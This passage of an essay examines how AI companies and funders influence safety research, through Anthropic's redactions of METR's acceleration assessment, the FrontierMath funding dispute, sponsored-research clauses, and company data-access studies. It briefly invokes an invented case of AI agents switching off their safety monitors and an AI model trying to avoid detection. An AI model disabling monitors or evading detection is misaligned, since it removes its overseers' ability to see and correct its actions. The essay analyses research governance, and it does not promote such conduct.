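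One of the redactions affected a particularly important conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A bottleneck might be a shortage of computing power for experiments, which would limit progress however quickly AI wrote the code. Anyone forecasting the next two years would want to see the redacted analysis, perhaps more than the estimate of Anthropic's current pace.

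By METR's own four tests, the November cuts come out much worse than those in the Opus 4.6 report:

| Test | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | A label for each cut, which METR checked | A general reason, which METR reported but did not endorse, according to Brinsa |
| Balance | Reasonable, except for part of one passage | Readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" |
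| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Important to METR's conclusions |

The cuts left METR's highest-level conclusions intact, but they may have made the finding look less certain than METR's evidence supports. A sceptic who reads only the public version could reasonably point to the figure of 1.4, or to the assumptions that give 1.1, and decide that not much has changed. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish.

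However, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. A different team might have studied the same material and settled on 1.5. METR is unlikely to have invented anything, but its conclusion depends on many judgment calls, most of which outsiders can't examine.

### Anthropic's reason and Parliament's request

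Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made a similar argument on X. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

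The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, was already interested in the problem. On 18 November its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including independent verification of companies' safety claims and the lack of legal powers to access models.

Nine days later Byrne wrote to Anthropic. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company until 4 December to provide the full text or explain why it had made each redaction to the evidence.

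Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. She refused to provide the full report or the missing information, giving essentially the same reason METR had already published. She called the loss of verifiability a trade-off the company continues to assess.

If Faisal's account of the request is right, White answered only part of it, because she gave one explanation for all the cuts. Anthropic had given a separate reason for each of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report. The November cuts are more numerous and some are hard to describe, so listing them all might have been difficult. But METR had already published a table of the important evidence, and the company could have given a reason for each item in it.

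Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee".

This is a strong reply to the reason White gave. Other developers would learn nothing from a document that a few MPs read in private, unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, or about other countries' legislatures asking for the same treatment, but White mentioned neither in the letter.

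Byrne's other claim, that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, is less convincing. White pointed out in a letter that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on companies to slow down and had proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. If faster progress is dangerous, there is a safety reason not to help rivals speed up. But withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company would have a motive to withhold it even without that safety reason.

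### Public evidence or trusted judgment

Cotra made her case for public evidence in September 2026, before METR finished the assessment. She thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require industry-wide technical standards, including international ones. In her view, nobody is ready to write them, because companies, scientists and governments lack a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works.

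Engineers need enough detail about another company's methods to try them on their own systems. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, and Cotra says attempts to do so have proved very difficult. Researchers therefore learn about other companies' work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, which usually aren't detailed enough to help much.

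Publishing evidence also lets outside scientists take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but they have much less to gain than company employees from going faster. Cotra expects that standards would balance safety and speed very differently if these scientists helped write them.

She does not think companies should publish everything. She accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will redact intellectual property. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible, they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment falls well short of this because so much of the evidence was both ambiguous and secret.

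Secrecy is easiest to justify when the information would help attackers, who might include an AI model trying to avoid detection. Outside scientists rarely need to know the exact weaknesses of a company's monitoring to judge how well it works.

Competition is more complicated, because the fact that a finding would help rivals can be a reason to publish it or to withhold it. If Anthropic found a better way to catch a model that was hiding its actions, the public would benefit from other developers copying it, but copying a way for AI to run experiments twice as fast might make the whole industry more dangerous. Most of what Cotra wants engineers to share concerns safeguards, whereas METR's assessment was about speed, so Anthropic had a better argument for secrecy here than it would have for a report on its monitoring.

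A company can sometimes publish a result without the method behind it. For example, it could say that a shortage of computing power had not slowed most of its projects, without saying how much computing power it had. This doesn't always work, because the result itself may be what the company needs to keep secret. A rival that learns a certain kind of automation succeeds has a good reason to invest in it, even without knowing how it was done.

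Anthropic could also promise to publish the missing evidence after a year, since this kind of information usually loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Scientists could then check how good METR's judgment was, which would help them decide how far to trust its next report. But the evidence would come late for anyone making decisions now, especially because, by METR's main estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in the past year.

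Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts, but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise. That seems reasonable for this report, because even the redacted version was useful. He says it persuaded many people to expect faster progress, and Cotra relied on it when she judged that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

It would be more worrying if evaluators accepted whatever cuts a company asked for as a general policy, because the company would have little reason to ask for fewer. Readers would also have to rely more on METR's reputation each time, and outsiders would have had little chance to find out whether METR deserved it.

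### Showing the full text to someone in private

Companies usually justify redactions by citing harms from competitors or attackers, so a company could show the unredacted report to someone who is neither. The main candidates are a parliamentary committee, a government body with technical staff, and a second evaluator.

A committee has democratic authority and can question ministers about what it learns. But METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it, so MPs would probably struggle to check the analysis without expert help. They could more easily check, for example, whether the public version fairly describes the missing material.

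Byrne also relies on Anthropic's cooperation, because his second letter is a request and mentions no penalty for refusing. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should want to see the full report and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena is a legal order, so access would depend less on the company's goodwill. It would also be more hostile, and other companies might respond by refusing to let evaluators write such reports.

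Britain's AI Security Institute would be better equipped to understand the evidence. White's letter calls Anthropic's work with the institute on the safety and security of its models an important collaboration, so the company already trusts it with some sensitive matters. The institute could read the full assessment and advise Byrne's committee without passing on the details. But Anthropic refused to submit its latest model for testing in September, which suggests that it would not automatically agree to this arrangement.

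A second evaluator may be the best choice when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic gave another team the evidence METR saw, and that team made its own estimate before discussing it with METR. If the team also arrived at about two, readers could be more confident in METR's judgment. If it arrived at 1.3, they would learn that the answer depends heavily on who interprets the evidence. The team would only have to publish a number and a few sentences. METR's work took roughly 27 person-weeks, but a second team could probably finish sooner because METR has already found out which data matter.

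This check would be imperfect because the second evaluator would depend on Anthropic for access, just as METR does, and Anthropic might prefer a friendly one. The field is also small, so the two teams could easily share the same assumptions. Having METR or a government body choose the second team would help.

Private access would not achieve what Cotra wants, because other companies' engineers and most outside scientists would still lack the evidence they need to develop standards. At most, the private readers could tell the public whether METR's conclusions hold up. To do that, they would need permission to say what they concluded, including that they disagreed with METR or thought Anthropic had cut too much. If Anthropic gave Byrne's committee a copy on condition that its members never commented on it, the MPs would be better informed, but everyone else would still have to rely on METR's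 account.

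## Funders' rights over research results

A funder can influence results before there is a draft for a company to redact, by choosing which questions to pay for. It can also write rights over the results into the funding contract. This matters most for universities and nonprofits, which do a lot of AI safety research and depend on grants to do it.

### Influence without editing

In the invented monitor case, nobody would produce the 23% figure if the funder paid for research on stopping models from switching off monitors but not for measuring how often models switch them off.

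Every funder has to choose which questions to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, for example, invited technical research on the risk that AI systems could be misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* favours projects that develop ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. A researcher who wanted to document the failures of one company's safeguards might fit that description less easily than one who wanted to build a better safeguard.

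Funders may also help reshape proposals. The Alignment Project gave shortlisted applicants about a month to refine theirs with a "Research Sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions, such as a narrower focus. Expert advice probably improves most proposals, but if it leads applicants to drop an awkward question, readers of the final paper won't be able to tell that anyone considered asking it.

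Renewal gives a funder influence over later work too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger grants to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Grants with a stated amount total about $50 million since 2022, and about $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch's staff would therefore have good reason to worry about offending Coefficient, even if Coefficient had no contractual right to see a draft. The grants don't show that Coefficient has ever asked Epoch to change a result.

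A funder can also hide its involvement. Readers then can't take the funder's interests into account, and the people doing the work can't decide whether they want to help that funder.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch created to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it.

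On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

A contractor who had worked on the project complained in a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told contributors to keep their problems strictly confidential and not even to email about them, and many assumed no AI company would have the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply. Fortune (2025) reported the apology and quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

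Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but got only shortly before the o3 launch.

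Epoch's two explanations of the secrecy do not quite match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". Epoch later said the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both could be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about the company funding without giving the name. On that reading, OpenAI was responsible for keeping its name secret, but Epoch was responsible for many contributors not knowing that a company was involved.

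The secrecy affected how people could interpret o3's score. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if it kept its word, it could have used the problems to compare experimental versions of a model and keep whichever did best, which its competitors could not do. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. He also said Epoch was still developing that set, whereas Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that it already existed.

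None of this amounts to softening a safety finding. OpenAI had no right to approve Epoch's scores, and if its access to the problems did inflate o3's result, the model would have looked more capable than it was, and so more worrying from a safety perspective. Marcus's charge goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. But people had to judge the score without knowing that OpenAI owned the test.

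Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It has kept at least the promise of public disclosure, stating on the page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's client list includes two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them a data audit. In June 2026 Epoch announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems and had corrected or removed them. If the audit contributed to this work, the funder's involvement made the benchmark more accurate.

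Epoch now says that when it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This is one of several considerations, not a strict requirement. Epoch also accepts some work that it can't publish, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics.

### The usual clauses

OpenAI was effectively a customer buying a product from Epoch. A company that pays for a university study normally signs a sponsored research agreement, and most of these cover the same few points:

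| Clause | Usual terms | Possible effect on the monitor finding |
|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | The sponsor gets the draft 30 to 60 days before submission | It points out that the monitor crashed in six runs, or prepares its reply to the press |
| Delay | Often another 30 to 90 days, so that someone can file a patent | The paper misses a conference deadline |
| Confidential information | The sponsor can remove what it supplied in confidence | The 35% figure goes, if it came from confidential reasoning logs |
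| Approval | Universities usually refuse this | The sponsor can block the paper |
| Ownership | The university owns the results and the sponsor gets a licence or an option to buy one | If the sponsor owned the logs instead, the authors might be unable to let anyone check the 23% |

The reasons a contract allows for delaying publication matter as much as the length of the delay. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* permit a delay "for the sole purpose of seeking patent protection". A sponsor with this clause can't hold a paper back to release a product first. If a contract gives the sponsor 90 days without stating a purpose, the sponsor can use them for any reason.

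Recipients can also set their own terms. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, says in its *Organizational Policies and Terms* that it may consider comments from donors but accepts no conditions on its findings or publications. A well-funded institute can insist on such terms more easily than a researcher whose only offer comes from a sponsor who wants more control.

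A famous medical case shows the harm an approval clause can do. In the late 1980s Boots, a drug company, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper alternatives. Boots expected its drug to prove better, but Dong found that the drugs were equivalent. The contract required the company's written consent for publication. Under threat of legal action, Dong withdrew the paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. The journal did not publish it until 1997, and in the meantime patients and insurers kept paying extra for the brand. Boots objected to the study's methods, but it could have published its objections alongside the paper.

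### Why universities refuse a veto

Many universities forbid their staff to accept this kind of clause. Stanford's policy on openness in research allows a delay, generally of no more than 90 days, for patents or for the sponsor's comments. The delay is allowed only if there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes.

Universities disagree more about subtler kinds of control. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools about contracts for company-funded trials. More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, which leaves it with less need to revise, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses.

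American universities also have a legal reason to refuse a veto. Under US export controls, showing certain technical information to a foreign citizen, even a student in an American laboratory, counts as exporting it and may require a licence. Information from "fundamental research" is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it. The regulations define fundamental research as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

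A sponsor can still review drafts solely to catch confidential information that it gave the researchers, or to protect patents if this causes only a temporary delay. But a university that gives the sponsor a right to approve the conclusions can lose the exemption, even if the sponsor never objects to anything. The results can qualify again once the restriction ends. The same problem arises when a defence agency insists on approving publication.

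Losing the exemption does not always mean the laboratory needs a licence, because the controls cover only some technologies and depend on the researcher's nationality. A study of how often chatbots flatter their users would probably not need one. But someone has to check, and a university with students from many countries would rather avoid doing so for every project. The exemption also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends the laboratory the weights of a secret model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the university can't treat them as exempt just because it plans to publish its findings.

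These rules protect researchers only if someone at the university reads the contract. They don't protect a nonprofit that has no such policy, or a professor who does the same work privately as a consultant.

### The Alignment Project's terms

The Alignment Project is one of the largest public funders of research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The UK AI Security Institute, which leads it, later announced the first 60 grants, totalling £27 million, and new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI said in the UK government announcement that its support "complements our internal alignment work". According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund is closed to applications and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

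Company money in a shared fund is less of a problem than a direct grant, because a researcher whose work annoys one backer may still get money from another. But each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a company could presumably decline to fund a project likely to embarrass it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent ministry, has published a sample agreement for projects it funds itself. In it, DSIT does not ask for a right to approve research findings. The recipient owns what it produces, and research grants can cover the cost of publishing and publicising results. DSIT also gets a permanent licence to publish the material, so it could release results that a university preferred not to publish.

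The confidentiality clause is less clear. The definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, which on its own would cover every result. But recipients need written consent only to disclose confidential information "belonging to the Authority", and the results belong to the recipient. The sensible reading is that researchers can publish freely. A cautious university lawyer would still want that in writing, but the institute says the agreement is typically not negotiable.

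The department can also change a project's scope or funding with reasonable written notice, while the recipient may not change the project at all. It reviews each grant monthly and pays monthly in arrears. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, without giving a reason. If an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the grant, the department can stop paying and demand its money back.

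Most of these are ordinary protections for public money, and there is no reason to think the department wrote them with awkward findings in mind. But suppose a grant holder discovered halfway through that a safeguard the government had praised did not work. The department couldn't veto the paper, but it could cancel the rest of the grant, and the researcher would know this while writing. The signed agreements may differ from the published example, which still has a drafter's query in the margin near the disrepute clause about whether something needs changing.

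Other backers, including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, may use separate agreements with different conditions. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that this would depend on the project and the funding source, and that projects with venture capital might face extra restrictions on commercial or sensitive information. It tells applicants to check with their Research Sponsor "if they anticipate needing to publish results", which nearly all academics do. Applicants therefore could not tell from the fund's public documents whether a company backer would want to see a paper before publication.

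### Private and company grants

By default, Coefficient Giving publishes basic information about every grant and its reasons for making it, typically without showing the text to the recipient first. It prefers recipients to wait until it has paid them before they talk publicly about a grant. This preference applies to announcing the grant, not to publishing results, and the delay is much less serious than OpenAI's secrecy over FrontierMath because Coefficient Giving intends to disclose the grant itself.

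A funder could announce every grant and still require approval of every paper before publication. To judge how much control a private foundation or company has over results, a reader would need the publication clause of the grant agreement, which a paper's acknowledgements do not include. Company grants need the most care because the company may be funding research about itself. Some also come with access to data or unreleased models, which brings further restrictions.

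No well-documented case of an outside funder rewriting an AI safety finding has come to light. The FrontierMath dispute was about secrecy and access, and the edits to Google's papers came from the authors' employer. Funders may rarely interfere, or researchers may quietly accept their comments, since someone hoping for another grant has little reason to make them public.

### What medicine has measured

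Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. The most thorough summary is a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues (2017). They combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would.

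This does not prove that sponsors changed anything. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to succeed. They may also choose a weak comparison, such as too low a dose of a rival's drug, which produces a favourable result without any editing. Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies did at least as well as others on standard measures of quality, so a checklist of good methods would not have revealed the difference.

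Another of their results bears more directly on softening. In six papers that examined whether studies' conclusions agreed with their results, the two agreed only 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in others (0.70 to 0.98). The choice of drug or dose doesn't easily explain this difference, because each study's conclusions were compared with its own results.

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) obtained the protocols, or research plans, of 44 company-initiated clinical trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions.

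Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the company a right to review or disapprove manuscripts. The team could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles did not report the agreement. In 25 cases the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions.

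The figure of 393 includes rights to review as well as rights to block, so it overstates how many companies had a veto. Neither study shows how often companies used their rights, but both show that readers of the published articles usually could not have known that these rights existed. The same was true for readers of the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper.

The size of the effect in medicine tells us little about its size in AI. A drug trial has a fairly clear favourable result, and a company can lose a product if the trial fails. An AI safety study may have no clearly favourable result, and its funder may be a charity that, if anything, prefers alarming results. That preference could also bias findings, by exaggerating risks rather than softening them. The incentives are most similar to those in medicine when an AI company pays for a study of its own model.

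The two contract studies would be hard to repeat for AI. They were possible because ethics committees had kept the protocols and let researchers read them years later. Most AI safety experiments involve no patients and need no ethics approval, so the publication terms stay in the files of the funder and the recipient. DSIT's agreement allows the department to publish the signed contract, except for confidential information. If other funders published their contracts this way, researchers could at least count how many AI safety grants give the funder a right to review, delay or block the results.

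## Academic studies that use a company's data

A company can influence a study by controlling the data, even if it doesn't pay the researchers. Suppose a university team wants to know how often AI agents switch off monitors in ordinary use. Only the developer has the logs, and it can refuse to share them or share a summary that leaves out whether a monitor was running. Either way, the team couldn't answer its question, even if it were completely free to publish.

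*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* contrasts this with older cases of industry bias, such as tobacco and medicine, where academics can often generate their own data. Social media companies have exclusive access to their data, which gives them more influence over what outsiders can study and which academics get to study it. AI companies are in a similar position. Anyone can test a public model, but only its developer knows how millions of people use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders must choose between the labs' own analyses, which often answer the labs' questions, and public collections of conversations, which contain more casual use.

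Companies can also take access away. In July 2021 Facebook removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting its political advertising without permission, according to *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*. Researchers who hope to use a company's data again therefore have a reason for caution, like grant holders who hope for renewal.

### The 2020 election study

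The best-documented attempt to give academics both company data and control over their papers began in August 2020. Facebook (2020), which later renamed itself Meta, announced a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US presidential election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside academics and chose 15 others. Facebook's published terms were unusually generous:

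- Facebook would not pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions.
- It could review papers but not approve or reject them, and could remove only confidential or personally identifiable information.
- The team would register its hypotheses and analysis plans in advance and release them with the results, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome one.
- The contract would be public.
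- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would observe the project and comment on it publicly.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), states that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and control over the text, and that Meta could not block any results. Some of the authors were Meta employees.

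Their experiment also shows why academics wanted the partnership, since no outsider could have run it without Facebook's help. For three months, Facebook showed some of 23,377 consenting users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The team found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes it had registered in advance, including hostility towards the other party, and could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

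### "Independence by permission"

Wagner was the rapporteur, an observer who reports on how a project worked. According to an interview with him, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he watched 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In *Science* he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he argued that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his harsher conclusion that this "is not independent at all".

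His reasons mostly concern decisions that the team made before anyone wrote a paper. The academics could have gained access to the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they wanted no financial tie to the company. This made them more dependent on Meta's researchers, who kept the individual records while the academics checked code and watched analyses over a shared screen.

Meta also limited which experiments the academics could run. They could ask users to leave Facebook for a while, or show users posts in chronological order. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization or false beliefs, but Meta refused. This restriction could easily favour the company, because if a new feature had worked, people would have asked why Meta had not adopted it.

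The academics also didn't always know what to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted its paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. When reminded of the refusal, the researcher explained that a different paper in the project used other kinds of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

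Meta's researchers recommended finishing the papers on the experiments first, and had told Wagner that the experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the plan. But the first headlines were largely about how little Facebook seemed to matter.

Other evidence is more favorable to Meta. Wagner and several of the researchers said the company supplied virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Yet Wagner also wrote that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison collection of press coverage. Both accounts can be true if the academics mostly requested data they thought they could get.

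Calling the research "not independent at all" seems too strong, because the academics controlled what the papers said. When they and Meta disagreed about methods, the academics decided. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, which left them little time to pressure anyone. Meta did, however, have a large say in which papers were possible.

The academics also had no control over how Meta described their work. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed their "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarization. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, called this a straw man because no serious analyst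 claims that social media is the only cause. Wagner and the journal *Science* also thought Clegg had gone too far. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. An executive can therefore soften a finding for people who read only the press statement, without changing the paper's wording.

### Facebook changed the feed during the study

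Another of the 2023 papers compared Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with a chronological one. Readers could conclude from it that the algorithm was not a major source of misinformation. An article carried by NYU calls this "something of a surprise", because researchers had spent almost a decade gathering evidence that Facebook amplifies low-quality content.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and several colleagues challenged this interpretation in a letter to *Science*. Around the election, Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm as an emergency measure to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the control group. Readers who assumed the result applied to ordinary months could therefore judge the usual algorithm too favorably. The original researchers stood by their results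 for the period they had studied, but accepted that a different version of the algorithm might have produced different ones.

Meta had an obvious reason, unrelated to the research, to make the changes. Still, registering a plan in advance and controlling the text cannot protect academics if the company changes what they are measuring. For a live experiment, the company should have to give the researchers a dated list of relevant changes and let them publish it.

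### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic started working with three outside teams that wanted to study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what task a user was working on, and Claude answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations, which the researchers never saw. Anthropic's software, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), grouped similar answers into clusters, dropped the smallest clusters to protect privacy, and gave the researchers a description and a count for each remaining cluster.

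Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists four grounds on which the company could review the teams' work: user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The company had no other say in the content, and the teams could publish findings that were inconvenient for it.

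| Team | Conversations | Main findings | Open-ended clusters cut or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | People often bring consequential work to Claude and usually direct it themselves | 1.9%, covering 4.28% of conversations |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | Claude's warmth goes together with more positive users, and its refusals with users pushing back (early results) | 3.33%, covering 3.85%, plus all the answers to one question |
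| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | Newer models seem to save users more time (early results) | 1.8%, covering 2.96% |

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the Stanford results, some of them unflattering, in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. About half of the conversations involved some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. People generally reworked Claude's output more as tasks became more important, but the share who did so fell from 60% for consequential tasks to 52% for the highest-stakes ones. The team warned that human oversight might weaken "precisely where it matters most".

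Anthropic wrote in its own announcement that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. Shao and colleagues' figure was 56%, but it excluded the 34% of conversations that had no task they could assess. The share of all conversations is therefore about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). The error was probably careless summarising and is much less serious than Clegg's statement, but it makes Claude look more important in people's work than the data support.

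As in the Meta study, Anthropic made many of the important choices before there was a draft. It picked teams it already knew and trusted, which is understandable for a pilot but makes the pilot a poor test of how the company would treat a hostile critic. It excluded business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its programming interface. It also assessed the proposals for legal risk, which is not one of the four grounds for reviewing the finished work. Awkward findings often carry legal risk, as Google's lawyers argued about Carlini's privacy paper. Anthropic says it did not steer the questions towards flattering answers, but outsiders can't know whether any team dropped a question at this stage.

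Even the disclosed removals are hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had removed fewer than 5% of conversations, ones "that did not comply with their usage policies". Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters describing misuse and held back only those that showed how users got around its safeguards. Someone who reads only the paper would probably assume that the data contain no misuse.

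### Accuracy as a reason to object

Three of Anthropic's four grounds are about keeping particular information from the public, but a reviewer can apply the fourth, accuracy, to any sentence, including the conclusion. Facebook's published terms did not include accuracy as a ground. Meta's researchers could argue that an analysis was wrong, and sometimes persuaded the academics, but they had no separate right to object on that basis.

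Anthropic seems to have used this ground sparingly. It checked how the teams' first write-ups described the methods, software and data, and requested some corrections, all about how the software works. Outsiders would be wise to listen to such corrections, since Anthropic's staff know their own software best. The company does not say whether a team could have refused one.

Anthropic went further with the Oxford study, removing all the answers to one question because it "strongly suspected" that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. It may well have been right, since Claude will find a fault in every conversation if researchers ask it to. But the company made this judgement before the Oxford team got the data, and it has not published the question. It could instead have handed over the answers with a warning and let the researchers decide whether to use them.

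Anthropic also wrote guidance for interpreting the results, warning that Claude's descriptions tend to "assume the worst", so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster about overconfidence. This is partly because Anthropic tells the software to prefer descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. In the guidance, Anthropic strongly advises against treating clusters as precise measurements of how often a harm occurs.

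This is sensible advice, but nearly all its examples are of findings that make Claude look worse than it is. The same software can also make Claude look better than it is. Claude classified people as being in charge in 72% of the Stanford conversations. Before using each question, Shao and colleagues compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the questions until all ten matched. A classifier that is wrong one time in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a perfect match was even more likely here because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those same ten conversations. Anthropic should ask for as much caution about the reassuring 72% as it does about findings of harm.

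The bigger difficulty is that nobody can check the conversations to settle a dispute about accuracy. Outside researchers can't see them, and Anthropic says its own staff can't either when they use the software for research. Suppose a team concluded that Claude encouraged risky medical decisions in 2% of health conversations, and Anthropic objected that "encouraged" was inaccurate. Neither side could produce the transcripts, so they would be left arguing over whose reading of a one-paragraph description was more plausible, and a company with a right to insist on accuracy would win whenever it chose to.

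### Clauses for an academic freedom agreement

University rules protect researchers from interference by many sponsors, but an academic freedom agreement that covers access to a company's data needs some additional terms.

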